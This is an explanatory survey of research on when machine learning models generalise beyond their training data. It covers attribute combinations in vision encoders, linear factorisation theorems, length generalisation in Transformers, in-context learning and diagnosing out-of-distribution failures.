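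Training on more combinations improved accuracy on unseen ones. On coloured MNIST, with ten digits, ten colours and the training set fixed at 60,000 images, the ResNet-50's accuracy on unseen pairs was 66.0 per cent when each value appeared in four combinations and 95.1 per cent when it appeared in eight. A vision Transformer reached 71.0 and 94.5 per cent. On FunnySprites, a harder dataset, the ResNet-50 reached only 80.1 per cent even when each value appeared in 13 of 14 combinations.

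With k fixed, increasing the number of values n also raised accuracy, even though training then covered a smaller share of the grid. This is possibly because the values are spread evenly over a fixed range, so with more sizes or colours, each new combination has closer neighbours in the training set.

### Decodable and linearly factored features

A network that fails on new combinations may still have learned the attributes. An attribute is decodable if a linear head trained on images of *all* the combinations can predict it from the features. Linear factorisation is a stronger property, in which each image's feature vector is the sum of one vector for its colour and one for its shape.

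Two sets of feature vectors in the plane illustrate the difference:

| Image | Linearly factored | Only decodable |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Blue square | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Red circle | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Blue circle | (1, 1) | (2, 0.4) |

Suppose the training set leaves out the blue circle. The natural head for shape then puts its boundary halfway between squares and circles, at a height of 0.5. In the factored case, the blue circle has a height of 1, so the head classifies it correctly. In the other case, its height is 0.4, so the head classifies it as a square. A head also trained on blue circles could put the boundary at 0.2 and classify all four images correctly. Shape is therefore decodable in both cases, but a head trained on three combinations classifies the fourth correctly only with the factored features.

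Uselis and colleagues measured both properties as they increased the share of attribute combinations in the training data. Their linearity score is an R², the share of the variation in the features explained by adding together one vector for each attribute value.

| Combinations in training | Decoding accuracy | Linear factorisation | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | Little | About chance |
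| 25–75% | 100% | Beginning to appear | 60–80% |
| Above 75% | 100% | R² above 0.8 | Above 90% on most data sets |

When the networks trained on about a quarter of the combinations, their features already contained everything needed to identify both attributes. Their own heads still made many mistakes because they had never trained on the missing combinations. When the networks trained on more than three quarters of the combinations, the colour and shape vectors were also nearly at right angles.

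The experiment doesn't prove that factorisation caused the higher accuracy, since both rose with coverage and the experiment didn't vary factorisation separately from coverage. The shares also aren't universal thresholds, because accuracy rose with n even when k stayed the same.

### When two combinations per value are enough

If the features are already linearly factored, a head needs far fewer combinations. Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations per attribute value (k = 2) are enough for a linear classifier to classify every unseen pair correctly. With 60 animals and 60 backgrounds, that is 120 of the 3,600 possible combinations.

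Let uᵢ be the vector for colour i and vⱼ the vector for shape j. The training cells are (1, 1), (2, 2), …, (n, n), together with (1, 2), (2, 3), …, (n − 1, n) and (n, 1). Averaging the features in each cell removes the effect of position and other free properties, provided they vary in the same way in every cell. This gives 2n equations of the form

uᵢ + vⱼ = average for cell (i, j)

with 2n unknown vectors. The paper describes the system as having full rank, but one equation is redundant. The sum of the equations for the diagonal cells equals the sum of the equations for the others, so there are only 2n − 1 independent equations. As with the chair prices, this leaves one shift free between the two sets of vectors. Requiring the colour vectors to sum to zero, and likewise the shape vectors, after subtracting the overall average, removes this freedom. The sums for unseen pairs are the same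 either way.

The pattern of cells matters, because two combinations per value were not enough in the two-block price table.

The proposition also assumes that the colour and shape vectors together span 2n − 1 dimensions, which keeps changes of colour distinct from changes of shape. If going from red to blue moved the features in the same direction and by the same amount as going from square to circle, a blue square and a red circle would have identical features, and no head could distinguish them.

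The most demanding assumption is that the encoder factors images of unseen combinations. In the experiments, encoders did this well only after training on more than three quarters of the combinations. Two combinations per value can be enough to fit a head, but the result doesn't establish how many the encoder must be trained on.

### Why stable heads need a rectangle

The proposition starts from factored features and shows that a good head exists. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, work in the other direction. They assume that a linear head succeeds on new combinations and ask what the features must look like. The encoder stays fixed, and gradient descent trains a new head on each of several permitted sets of combinations. They set three requirements:

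- Divisibility: the head can express every combination of attribute values.
- Transferability: after training on any permitted set, the head is right on all combinations.
- Stability: heads trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to each image.

The theorem covers attributes with two values each. For m attributes, the permitted sets may be all sets of 2^(m−1) + 1 combinations, just over half the total. Alternatively, each permitted set may consist of one combination and the m others that differ from it in a single attribute. Under either rule, the three requirements imply linear factorisation and that changes to different attributes move the features in perpendicular directions.

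With two attributes, both rules allow any three of the four combinations. Let a, b, c and d be the feature vectors of the red square, blue square, red circle and blue circle.

1. Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the max-margin head. Scale the colour head so that the nearest red and blue training images score −1 and +1. Among any three images, one colour occurs only once. That image must be the nearest of its colour, so it scores exactly −1 or +1.

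2. Each of the four images is the only one of its colour in one of the training sets. By stability, all the colour heads give the same scores. Both red images therefore score −1 and both blue images +1, whatever their shape. The same reasoning applies to the shape heads.

3. Let D = a − b − c + d, which is zero exactly when the features are linearly factored. The corresponding colour scores add up to −1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 0, and the shape scores also cancel. D is therefore perpendicular to the weight vector of every head.

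4. Max-margin weights are combinations of differences between training images. After training on a, b and c, the colour and shape weights together span the directions b − a and c − a, so D is perpendicular to both. After training on a, b and d, D must also be perpendicular to d − b. But D = (d − b) − (c − a), so D is perpendicular to itself and must be zero. The four points form a parallelogram.

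5. After training on a, b and c, the colour weights point to b from the nearest place on the segment between a and c, at right angles to that segment. The angle at a is therefore at most 90°. Training on a, b and d gives the same limit for the angle at b. These two angles of a parallelogram add up to 180°, so each is 90° and the parallelogram is a rectangle.

Linearly factored features can still lead to errors on new combinations if the attributes are not at right angles. Suppose the red square is at (0, 0), the blue square at (1, 0), the red circle at (−0.6, 1) and the blue circle at (0.4, 1), forming a slanted parallelogram. These features are linearly factored, and solving the equations from the first three images gives the fourth correctly. But a max-margin colour head trained on the first three puts its boundary at a horizontal position of 0.5, so it classifies the blue circle, at 0.4,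 as red. Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse, that factored features with right angles between attributes are sufficient in the same two-valued setting.

The word "requires" in the paper's title depends on the stability condition. If three images are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the blue circle is at (1.1, 0.9), a head trained on any three still classifies the fourth correctly. Its probabilities change slightly with the training set, which violates stability but would not matter to a user who only wanted correct answers. Real encoders also learn from a single data set, whereas the theorem holds the encoder fixed and retrains the head. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that approximate stability would be a more realistic requirement.

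They also prove that a linear head needs at least as many feature dimensions as there are attributes, however many values each attribute has. For example, three attributes with two values each have eight combinations, but three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so in two dimensions at least one combination has no region of its own. This minimum is much lower than the 2n − 1 dimensions that the two-combination result assumes. Features can distinguish every combination in a small space without being arranged so that a few combinations determine the rest.

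### How close pretrained models come

Pretrained encoders were trained on far more images than the networks in the controlled experiments. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with captions, while DINO learns from images alone. In 2025, Uselis and colleagues estimated vectors for colour, shape and other attributes from two combinations per value in CLIP, DINO and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, and used them to classify new combinations. The best model exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on at least one attribute in every data set. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape, size and rotation, but no model classified everything correctly.

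A small network trained on top of the frozen features still did better with more combinations. As the share of combinations in FunnySprites grew from 25 to 93 per cent, accuracy rose from 70 to 95 per cent with a large DINO model and from 64 to 84 per cent with a large CLIP model.

In their 2026 study, Uselis and colleagues surveyed many versions of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO. They first whitened the features, so that a few dominant directions could not inflate the linearity score (R²), and kept only the directions that linear heads use. R² was 0.4 to 0.6 for the pretrained models, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Vectors for changes in different attributes were close to perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 for an untrained encoder.

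Models with a higher R² also did better on unseen combinations when Uselis and colleagues trained linear heads on 10 per cent of the combinations and tested them on another 10 per cent. The theorem doesn't cover these data directly, because many of the attributes have more than two values. Part of the correlation also follows from how R² is calculated. It uses feature vectors from the whole grid, so a high score already means that the encoder places unseen combinations roughly where the sum predicts.

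### What image generators learn to predict

The kind of generator, as well as coverage, can affect whether it combines attributes successfully. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of generator on the same training combinations. DiT, a diffusion model, produces continuous values by removing noise step by step. MaskGIT represents an image as a grid of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and learns to fill in hidden tokens. After training on four of the eight combinations of gender, hair colour and smile, DiT generated plausible faces for the other four, while MaskGIT often produced distorted ones.

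DiT and MaskGIT differ in several ways, so Farid and colleagues changed one part at a time, using simple images with three two-valued attributes. Changing how the images were compressed or hiding parts of them during training made little difference to the final result. Making MaskGIT predict continuous values instead of choosing among tokens produced the largest improvement. Adding a second training goal, predicting continuous internal features, also helped MaskGIT but did not close the gap.

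One possible explanation is that a loss over discrete tokens penalises all wrong tokens equally, even those that stand for almost the same patch of image, while a continuous loss penalises near misses less. Farid and colleagues only hypothesise about how this leads to separate internal features for each attribute. In a trial on driving videos, the continuous model also did better on two unseen combinations of time of day and turning direction, although both models' accuracy was modest.

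Incomplete descriptions caused failures even in DiT. It learned all the combinations when training supplied the exact value of every attribute, such as the precise hue. Replacing exact values with two broad categories made some new combinations fail. Hiding each attribute's value 10 per cent of the time usually made generalisation fail, and doing both gave the worst results. The test descriptions were always complete, so the failures came from training. When a caption omits an attribute, the model has to work out from the images what varies, so the data must determine more.

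### Whether larger data sets will fill the gaps

A larger data set usually adds new combinations as well as more examples of old ones, so experiments with fixed combinations can't show what scaling up will achieve. But when Uselis and colleagues tabulated the adjectives and nouns in the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images, most adjective-noun pairs were missing.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) make the best case for scale in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They trained ordinary networks on artificial tasks, each combining a few modules from a larger collection, and gave the network a description of the active modules along with its input. Larger models and more training tasks both improved performance on new combinations. As the collection grew, the number of training tasks needed for an R² of 0.95 grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

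The networks also generalised without a convenient description of the task. When they had to infer the modules from a few worked examples, their performance on new combinations was 0.97. A linear decoder could not recover the modules from the input but could recover them from the networks' internal features, with an R² of 0.90, so the networks had built suitable features themselves, given enough varied tasks.

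Models therefore probably do not always need three quarters of all combinations. But Redhardt and colleagues also found that scale worked only when the training tasks included every module and linked them, as the known prices must link frames and fabrics. Their main tasks were mathematical functions, so the networks did not have to find objects in pixels.

The newest evidence from images is less encouraging. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models with about 90 million parameters on scenes with several objects. Each task had a grid of 100 combinations, such as ten colours and ten numbers of spheres. They removed up to eight of the grid's ten diagonals from training, leaving as few as 20 combinations, and kept the total number of images about the same. Performance on the missing combinations collapsed as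 they removed more, and increasing the data set from 10,000 to 100,000 images brought limited gains. New pairs of colours were easiest, new pairs of colour and number harder, and new pairs of colour and direction hardest.

With eight diagonals missing, each value still appeared in two combinations, which is enough for a head on factored features. But these generators also had to learn the features, and nothing in their design made them treat the attributes separately. The experiment is evidence against the idea that more images will help when the set of combinations stays the same. The generators were small by current standards, so it doesn't establish where the largest ones fail.

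*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) finds that how researchers divide combinations between training and test sets can greatly affect performance, whatever the architecture. A large model that does well on a benchmark of new combinations may therefore have learned to combine attributes, or its training set may have left few difficult combinations to test. Adding training images is most likely to help when they include combinations that link previously separate values, and the number of images alone doesn't show whether they do.

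## Sequence models, longer inputs and new tasks

Images in a grid of attributes all have the same form, but a text, a sum or a proof can be longer than any in the training data. A model that reads sequences therefore needs a representation of position that works at positions it never trained on.

### Labels that repeat

Aguilar and colleagues isolated the effect of position with a task in which the correct label depends only on position. The input is a sequence of random symbols, and the model must choose one of 256 labels at each position. The correct labels follow a random list of P entries that repeats every P positions. Training sequences contain four repetitions, and the test covers the next two. With P = 64, the model trains on positions up to 256 and must then label the following 128. Random guessing gives an error of 99.6 per cent.

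The three architectures compared were a Transformer, Mamba and S4D. A Transformer uses attention, which computes weighted averages at each position over the positions before it. Mamba and S4D are state-space models, which read one symbol at a time and update an internal state. In most versions, each symbol's vector also received a position encoding, a vector that depends only on the position t. The exact encoding (sin 2πt/P, cos 2πt/P) repeats every P positions, so every test position has the same encoding as a training position. The table gives the range of average errors beyond the training length for periods of 64, 128, 256 and 512.

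| Position encoding | Transformer | Mamba | S4D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact period | 0.0–0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard sinusoidal | 98.4–99.3% | 98.3–99.0% | 97.9–99.4% |
| One learned vector per position | 97.7–99.4% | 96.4–99.5% | 98.4–99.4% |
| Four learned frequencies | 32.9–66.7% | 66.3–99.6% | 7.4–59.6% |

Within the training length, the average errors in these rows were at most 0.6 per cent. A learned vector for each position can't work beyond that length because training never adjusts the vectors for later positions. The standard sinusoidal encoding uses 128 fixed frequencies. For P = 64, none has a period of exactly 64 (the nearest are 62.8 and 67.5), so each test position gets a combination of values that did not occur in training.

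A network with four learned frequencies can represent the answer, because training could set one of them to 2π/P. As in the earlier Transformer runs, success usually depended on the random seed. Runs probably fail because the four frequencies give each training position its own set of eight numbers, which lets the network memorise one label per position whatever the frequencies are. To benefit from the repetition, the network needs an almost exact frequency. With P = 64, a frequency error of 0.2 per cent shifts the pattern by half a position at t = 256, which matters because neighbouring labels are unrelated. Once the network has memorised the labels, no training error remains to push it towards that frequency.

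A single learned frequency makes memorising harder because all the positions crowd onto one circle. With this encoding, the error within the training length was above zero in 11 of the 12 combinations of architecture and period. In the remaining combination, S4D with P = 128, the error beyond the training length was also low, at 5.5 per cent.

The architecture can sometimes supply the period instead. For P = 512 and a state size of 16, S4D made no errors even without position encoding, probably because its internal state can oscillate. With state sizes of 64 and 256, the error rose to 81.5 and 98.9 per cent respectively.

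A repeating encoding does not guarantee that the predictions repeat, because attention and internal states also depend on the past, which keeps getting longer. The exact encoding's success was therefore shown by experiment and not guaranteed by the repetition, although it held when Aguilar and colleagues extended the test to 4,096 positions.

### Short programs that work at every length

Length generalisation means training on short inputs and predicting correctly on longer ones. It is possible because the same Transformer weights can process a sequence of any length, if the position encoding allows it. If the weights implement a procedure that is correct at every length, the model will extrapolate.

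Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a way to predict when this happens. They wrote procedures in RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one Transformer layer. It has no loops, because a Transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program may compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving them. According to their conjecture, a Transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

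- Realisability: a single Transformer can compute the correct next symbol at every length.
- Simplicity: a short RASP-L program can do so.
- Diversity: no shorter RASP-L program fits the training data but fails on longer inputs.

A learner that always chooses the shortest program that fits its training data needs diverse data to identify the correct program. In the count task, for example, a model given 2 and 5 must output 2, 3, 4, 5. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly at length 100. When all the training sequences had the same length, the models did not generalise at all, since a program that always stops after that many numbers fits such data as well as the correct program does.

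Copying shows the role of simplicity. If all the symbols in a string are different, the model can find the symbol it has just written in the original and output the one that follows it. A short RASP-L program can do this, and Transformers trained on strings of up to 40 symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly. But in a string such as "abaab", the letter a isn't always followed by the same letter. The model must keep track of its exact place, which RASP-L doesn't allow, and Transformers failed on longer strings. Transformers did generalise to longer inputs on sorting and on finding the most frequent symbol, which have short programs. They did no better than chance on addition in the usual format and on parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) at five or more symbols beyond the training length.

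Like the models that failed on the repeating labels, these models used learned position vectors. But Zhou and colleagues shifted the training examples to random places in a longer window, so training adjusted all the vectors. This fixed a gap in training coverage without changing the architecture.

A task that a short program can solve may still be hard to learn because, as *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) predicts, large, randomly initialised Transformers at first mix many computations together chaotically. The conjecture summarises experiments and does not describe how training finds the program.

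### A proof for an idealised learner

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of the conjecture using C-RASP, a related language whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. For each n, their idealised learner chooses a Transformer that matches the target on every input up to length n/2 while keeping a measure of complexity almost as low as possible. If a C-RASP program with only simple uses of position computes the target, then for all sufficiently large n the chosen Transformer is also correct on every input up to length n.

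The proof depends on identifying a correct algorithm from the training inputs. The complexity measure limits the learner to finitely many underlying algorithms, and each incorrect one makes a mistake at some input length. Once the training inputs are long enough to rule out all the incorrect ones, only algorithms that are correct at every length remain.

Huang and colleagues also proved that copying arbitrary strings and adding numbers of any length are outside the class covered by the theorem. Suppose Alice knows the first N symbols of an input and Bob knows the next N. For any fixed algorithm in the class, Alice can send Bob everything he needs to compute the output on his half in C log N bits, where C does not depend on N. But specifying an arbitrary string of N letters, each a or b, takes N bits. For long enough strings, Alice's message is therefore too short for Bob to reproduce her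 string.

These predictions were tested on Transformers trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols. On 17 simple formal languages, the models generalised to lengths of 101 to 150 for the 13 languages with a C-RASP program and failed for the other four. One of those four requires deciding whether the latest symbol other than e is a b. A recurrent network only needs to remember one symbol to do this, but C-RASP can't express it.

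*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes similar guarantees for an extended language, C*-RASP, which also allows a growing vocabulary. Both guarantees assume an idealised learner rather than ordinary training.

### How long the training inputs must be

The theorem guarantees success for sufficiently long training inputs but does not give the length. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no general formula can calculate it. To identify a target that has a C-RASP program of at most a given size, the training inputs must be long enough to distinguish any two different programs within that size. If an algorithm could calculate this length, it could also determine whether a program ever accepts any input, by trying every input up to that length. But C-RASP programs with two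 layers of counting can encode equations in whole numbers, accepting an input only if the equation has a solution, and no algorithm can decide whether every such equation has one. The required length therefore grows faster than any computable function of program size.

The result is less severe for Transformers that compute with fixed precision, as real hardware does. Yang and colleagues proved that, for these Transformers, training inputs whose length is exponential in the size of the program are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary.

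*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, October 2026) added the number of training examples to the calculation. One of its tasks is to detect whether a string contains all 15 letters of an alphabet. No string of 14 letters can contain them all, so a model that always answers "no" fits any number of such strings. Only about three in a million random strings of length 15 contain every letter, compared with 78 per cent at length 60, so longer strings provide evidence that adding more short strings may never provide.

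Their theorem generalises this example. For a fixed-precision Transformer and a target of the same kind, let C be a length at which agreement on *all* strings guarantees agreement everywhere. If the alphabet has s letters and the training strings are random with length up to K, the number of examples needed for a given error is proportional to 1/a(K), where

a(K) = probability of at least C successes in K trials, each with probability 1/s

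The proof tracks the comparison between the two models as they read a string. The comparison passes through at most C stages, never returning to an earlier one, and each random letter advances it with probability at least 1/s. With two letters and C = 10, a(10) is 1/1,024 and a(20) is 0.59, so doubling the string length from 10 to 20 cuts the number of examples in the guarantee by a factor of about 600. Longer strings add little further benefit, since a probability can't exceed 1.

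Henry and colleagues tested Transformers on strings five times as long as those in training. Using longer training strings could greatly reduce how many were needed, and more complex targets required both longer strings and more of them. The size of the trained model had little effect. But the theorem's constants are too large for predicting how much data a real model needs.

### Repairing addition

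Researchers have improved length generalisation on addition in many ways, and each fix supplies something that the ordinary set-up lacks.

To add two numbers written in the usual format, a model must match digits by place value, such as the tens in one number with the tens in the other. The distance between matching digits changes with the length of the numbers. Zhou and colleagues changed the representation by adding letters, called index hints, to mark the place of each digit, so that 54 + 37 becomes a5b4 + a3b7. The model can then find matching digits by looking for the same letter.

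*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) achieved a similar effect without extra symbols by giving digits of the same place value the same position vector. During training, the numbering starts at a random value so that the model also learns the vectors needed for longer numbers. According to *Position as Probability* (2025), models trained this way on numbers of up to 20 digits added 100-digit numbers with 97.9 per cent accuracy. *Position Coupling* (2024) also assigns matching positions to related digits, and tests addition on numbers of up to 200 digits.

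Carrying is a separate difficulty. In 381 + 619 = 1000, the first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the two numbers. A model that writes the answer from right to left needs only the current pair of digits and the carry from the previous column, so the program it has to learn is shorter. With index hints, Zhou and colleagues found that Transformers generalised to longer random sums in either order. But when every test sum had the longest possible chain of carries, only the models that wrote the answer in reverse generalised.

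Random training sums don't reveal the problem because long chains of carries are rare. A column passes on a carry without creating one itself only if its two digits add up to nine, which happens one time in ten. A shortcut that uses only the next five columns to the right therefore fails to determine the carry in just one case in 100,000. Zhou and colleagues removed this shortcut by training equally often on carry chains of every length. Transformers then generalised to long chains even in the usual order, with the same architecture and format, so the missing condition was coverage of long chains in the training data.

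Other fixes change how the model computes its answer. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) runs the same layers more times for longer problems and reports better length generalisation than its baselines. A scratchpad, where the model writes intermediate results before the answer, also helps with parity. After each 1, the model writes whether the count so far is odd or even, so each step requires only a small update. But a badly designed scratchpad can make a task harder. When Zhou and colleagues added one to the task of finding the most frequent symbol, accuracy on longer inputs fell because writing the scratchpad required a more complicated program than finding the answer directly.

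*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained Mamba to multiply using written steps and an external tool. After training with up to 20 digits in the first number, the model stayed accurate up to 1,000 digits, the longest length tested. Training with at most 5 or 10 digits gave less stable results.

Such results make it hard to say that "language models can't add long numbers" or "can't copy long strings" without naming the format, the training and the tools. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (July 2026), the most recent direct test of leading models, still found the weakness that the theory predicts for copying. It used strings of 128 to about 4,000 symbols, made from two distinct symbols. Every model's accuracy fell as the strings grew longer, and accuracy was also lower when more substrings were repeated. The theory concerns Transformers trained only on the task, so the match does not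 prove that the same mechanism is responsible in large models.

### Learning a new task from examples

A language model can often perform a new task after reading a few examples, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. The training data then consist of many tasks, so we have to judge coverage in the space of tasks.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, studied in-context learning with a simple space of tasks. Each task is a vector w of length 1 in ten dimensions, so the possible tasks form the surface of a sphere. A Transformer reads up to 50 pairs (x, y), where y = w · x, and predicts y for a new x. Training tasks come from a cap of the sphere, which contains every vector within an angle φ of a fixed direction. They trained 12 models with caps from φ = 15° to 180° and tested them on tasks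 at every angle from that direction.

With caps of up to about 120°, the models did well on tasks inside the cap and worse on tasks outside it. With wider caps, they performed about equally well on all tasks, including those almost opposite the centre of the cap. When the outputs contained noise with a variance of 0.25, the threshold rose to about 135°.

The threshold was close to 120° in both three and ten dimensions, although a 120° cap contains 75 per cent of the sphere in three dimensions and 94 per cent in ten. A fixed share of the task space therefore can't explain the threshold. Reducing the Transformer from ten layers to two or three didn't change the threshold either. In nonlinear versions, it was about 60° or 135°, depending on how the tasks were drawn.

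The number of training tasks also mattered. With few tasks, the models memorised them and failed on new ones, even inside the cap. With many tasks from a narrow cap, the models learned to handle new tasks only inside that cap. Models trained on many varied tasks generalised to the whole sphere.

Even a wide cap doesn't identify the general rule. Ordinary least squares recovers any w on the sphere from ten noise-free examples with linearly independent inputs. On training tasks, a rule restricted to vectors inside the cap gives the same answers with those ten examples and does better with fewer. The best possible fit to the training distribution is therefore a rule that can't solve tasks outside the cap. Goddard and colleagues point out that their models could generalise only because the models failed to reach this optimum. A specialised rule offers less advantage when the cap is wider, which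 may be why the models stopped learning one as the cap widened.

All the tasks in the main experiment are linear functions, so generalising to the rest of the sphere does not require a new kind of function. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* that Transformers may struggle on tasks that require functions unlike those in pretraining. The models behaved as if they selected a kind of function learned in pretraining and fitted it to the examples. In terms of the three conditions, many varied tasks can improve coverage within a family of functions, but the target still has to belong to a family the model has learned.

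Coverage can also be inadequate when all the tasks are linear. Goddard and colleagues cite an experiment by Hill, Eyre and Creager in which Transformers did not generalise to test vectors perpendicular to all the training vectors. Those training vectors left out some directions, whereas the vectors in even a narrow cap together span the whole space.

### Recombining steps of reasoning

Language models that reason in writing combine several operations in one solution. Developers usually train them in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions and receives a reward for those that succeed. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) offers an explanation of why combining the two stages helps with new problems.

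A solution can be divided into skills and routing. A skill is a local operation, such as substituting one expression into another. Routing determines which earlier result each skill uses. If every training problem comes with one standard solution, a skill may always appear with the same routing, and the model can reproduce the solutions without learning to separate the two. The small robot training set had the same weakness because each object always appeared with the same button.

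Kong and colleagues prove that worked solutions alone can't certify a step that occurs only in valid solutions missing from the training data. Reinforcement learning can supply this evidence because the model tries other solutions. Suppose a useful step appears in 10 per cent of its attempts, and that attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time with the step and 20 per cent without it. Among successful attempts, the step then appears in

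(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25 per cent

Rewarding success therefore makes the step more common, but only if the model sometimes tries it. Supervised fine-tuning first has to get the model to use each skill at least occasionally.

To test this account, Kong and colleagues trained language models on three-step text-transformation problems and tested them on new combinations, including some with four steps. Reinforcement learning on combined problems taught the individual skills just as well as training on each one directly, and it also let the models solve new combinations. When a skill or a type of routing was left out of reinforcement learning, adding isolated examples of it did not make up for the omission. The models needed problems that combined it with other steps, because an isolated example does not show how a skill's result feeds into the next step.

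The best results came from training on worked solutions that together covered every skill and type of routing, followed by reinforcement learning on combinations missing from those solutions. This differs from the earlier experiments in that the model produces part of its own training coverage. The proof that the separate modules can be recovered still assumes that they leave distinguishable traces in the solutions, and the controlled tests used artificial text problems. Kong and colleagues also compared openly available language models before and after reinforcement learning, and found that they recombined familiar steps more often afterwards.

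## How to tell which condition has failed

A model that fails outside the range of its training data may need better features, a different model class, or training data from new regions. Error within the training range is often low in all three cases, so an ordinary held-out test can't show which change is needed. Nearly every test that can distinguish the three cases requires some labelled examples from outside that range.

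### Whether the test inputs are new at all

Inputs that look new to a person may lie well within the training data in representation space. Li, Rubungo and colleagues looked for this in models that predict the formation energy of crystals (*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, 2024). They built more than 700 tests from three databases. Each test left one group of materials out of training, such as every compound containing a particular element or every crystal with a certain symmetry.

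Most of these tests were easy. On one database, a graph neural network reached an R² above 0.95 in 85 per cent of the tests that left an element out of the training data. Boosted decision trees, a much simpler method, did so in 68 per cent.

To find out why, Li and colleagues projected the models' representations onto a plane and estimated how densely the training materials surrounded each test material. They counted a test material as inside the training region if this density exceeded a fixed threshold.

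| Materials left out of training | Share inside the training region |
|---|---|
| Any element from the fifth period | 93% |
| Five or more elements | 92% |
| Magnesium | 76% |
| Oxygen | 13% |
| Hydrogen | 13% |

The rows come from different databases and models. R² was close to zero for the oxygen compounds outside the region and above 0.9 for the few inside it. By this measure, the test on crystals with five or more elements mostly required interpolation, although other researchers had presented success on it as an emergent ability of large models.

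An element missing from the training data can still lie inside the region the data covers, because most of the models describe elements by properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, which place it near similar elements. One language model instead used text descriptions, in which each element is only a symbol. It did well on familiar materials but was the worst model in most of the tests with a missing element.

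More training data also affected the easy and hard tests differently. For crystals with five or more elements, the error fell steadily as the training set grew. For hydrogen compounds in the largest database, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million hydrogen-free materials raised the error about fivefold, because the models increasingly overestimated the energies. If more data keeps reducing the error inside the window but not outside it, adding more of the same kind will probably not help outside the window.

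Choosing the model with the lowest ID error is also less reliable on the hard tests. For hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, the random forest ranked first or second despite its poor ID accuracy. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (2025) also warns that good ID performance does not guarantee good OOD performance in every setting.

The density check is only a rough guide. It depends on a two-dimensional projection and a hand-picked threshold, and Li and colleagues found that density was only loosely related to the errors for individual materials.

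### Changing one part at a time

If the test inputs are outside the training region, a developer with some labelled examples from the new region can keep the features fixed and refit only the head. The refit should use the old and new examples together. A straight line fits either arm of |x| perfectly, so refitting on the new arm alone would wrongly suggest that straight lines are a suitable class.

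Suppose the refitted head does well on fresh examples from both regions. The features then keep the necessary distinctions and the class contains a good function, so the original data or training procedure must have led to the wrong one. If the refitted head does badly, a second refit with a much more flexible head can show whether the class was too narrow. These are the patterns to expect, given plenty of data for the refits:

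| Fault | Error inside the window | Same class, refitted on both regions | Flexible class, refitted on both regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features merge inputs with different answers | High if training includes such inputs | Fails | Fails |
| Class leaves out the target | High if the missing part matters in training | Fails | Works |
| Data don't determine the function | Low, unless data are scarce everywhere | Works | Works |
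| Features misplace the test inputs | Low | Depends on the class | May work, but only near the new data |

Misplaced inputs are the hardest fault to recognise. A flexible network that receives raw x can fit the sine from −π to 3π once it has data there, which makes missing coverage look like the only problem. But the network would probably fail again from 3π to 5π, so it helps to hold out a third region beyond the new data for testing.

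If the features have the wrong frequency, even a flexible head can fail after refitting. For example, suppose the features repeat every 400° and the head is refitted on data from 0° to 720°. Angles of 10° and 410° then have the same features, so the head must give them the same output, although their sines are 0.17 and 0.77.

A successful refit also doesn't prove the features were as good as they could be. In the earlier example with four coloured shapes, either better features or a fourth training image would have fixed the failure.

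The materials study contains a partial version of the head test. For oxygen compounds, the graph network consistently predicted energies that were too high, so its R² was poor, but its predictions had a correlation of 0.9 with the true energies. A linear correction can remove much of this kind of error, which suggests the network's features still ranked the compounds well. Li and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the first model's errors and correct them. For hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, these corrections depended mainly on chemical composition and much less on crystal structure, so the errors seem to come from what the models had learned about chemistry.

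Two faults can hide each other, as Aguilar and colleagues' full results for planetary orbits show. Each cell gives the error outside the training window, with the error inside the window in brackets.

| | Raw values | Logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 79.0% (6.9%) | 60.9% (4.4%) |
| Least squares | 63.1% (26.0%) | 3.8% (4.2%) |

Starting with the network on raw values, changing only the features still leaves an error of 60.9 per cent, and changing only the class leaves 63.1 per cent. Making both changes solves the problem, although either result alone might suggest that the change was pointless. If no single change helps, the next step is to try them in pairs.

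The same experiments include a case of merged inputs. Without the star's mass, least squares on the logarithm of orbit size makes the same prediction for equal orbits around light and heavy stars. Its error rose to 16.4 per cent inside the window and 21.2 per cent outside, so the fault could be detected with data from inside the window alone.

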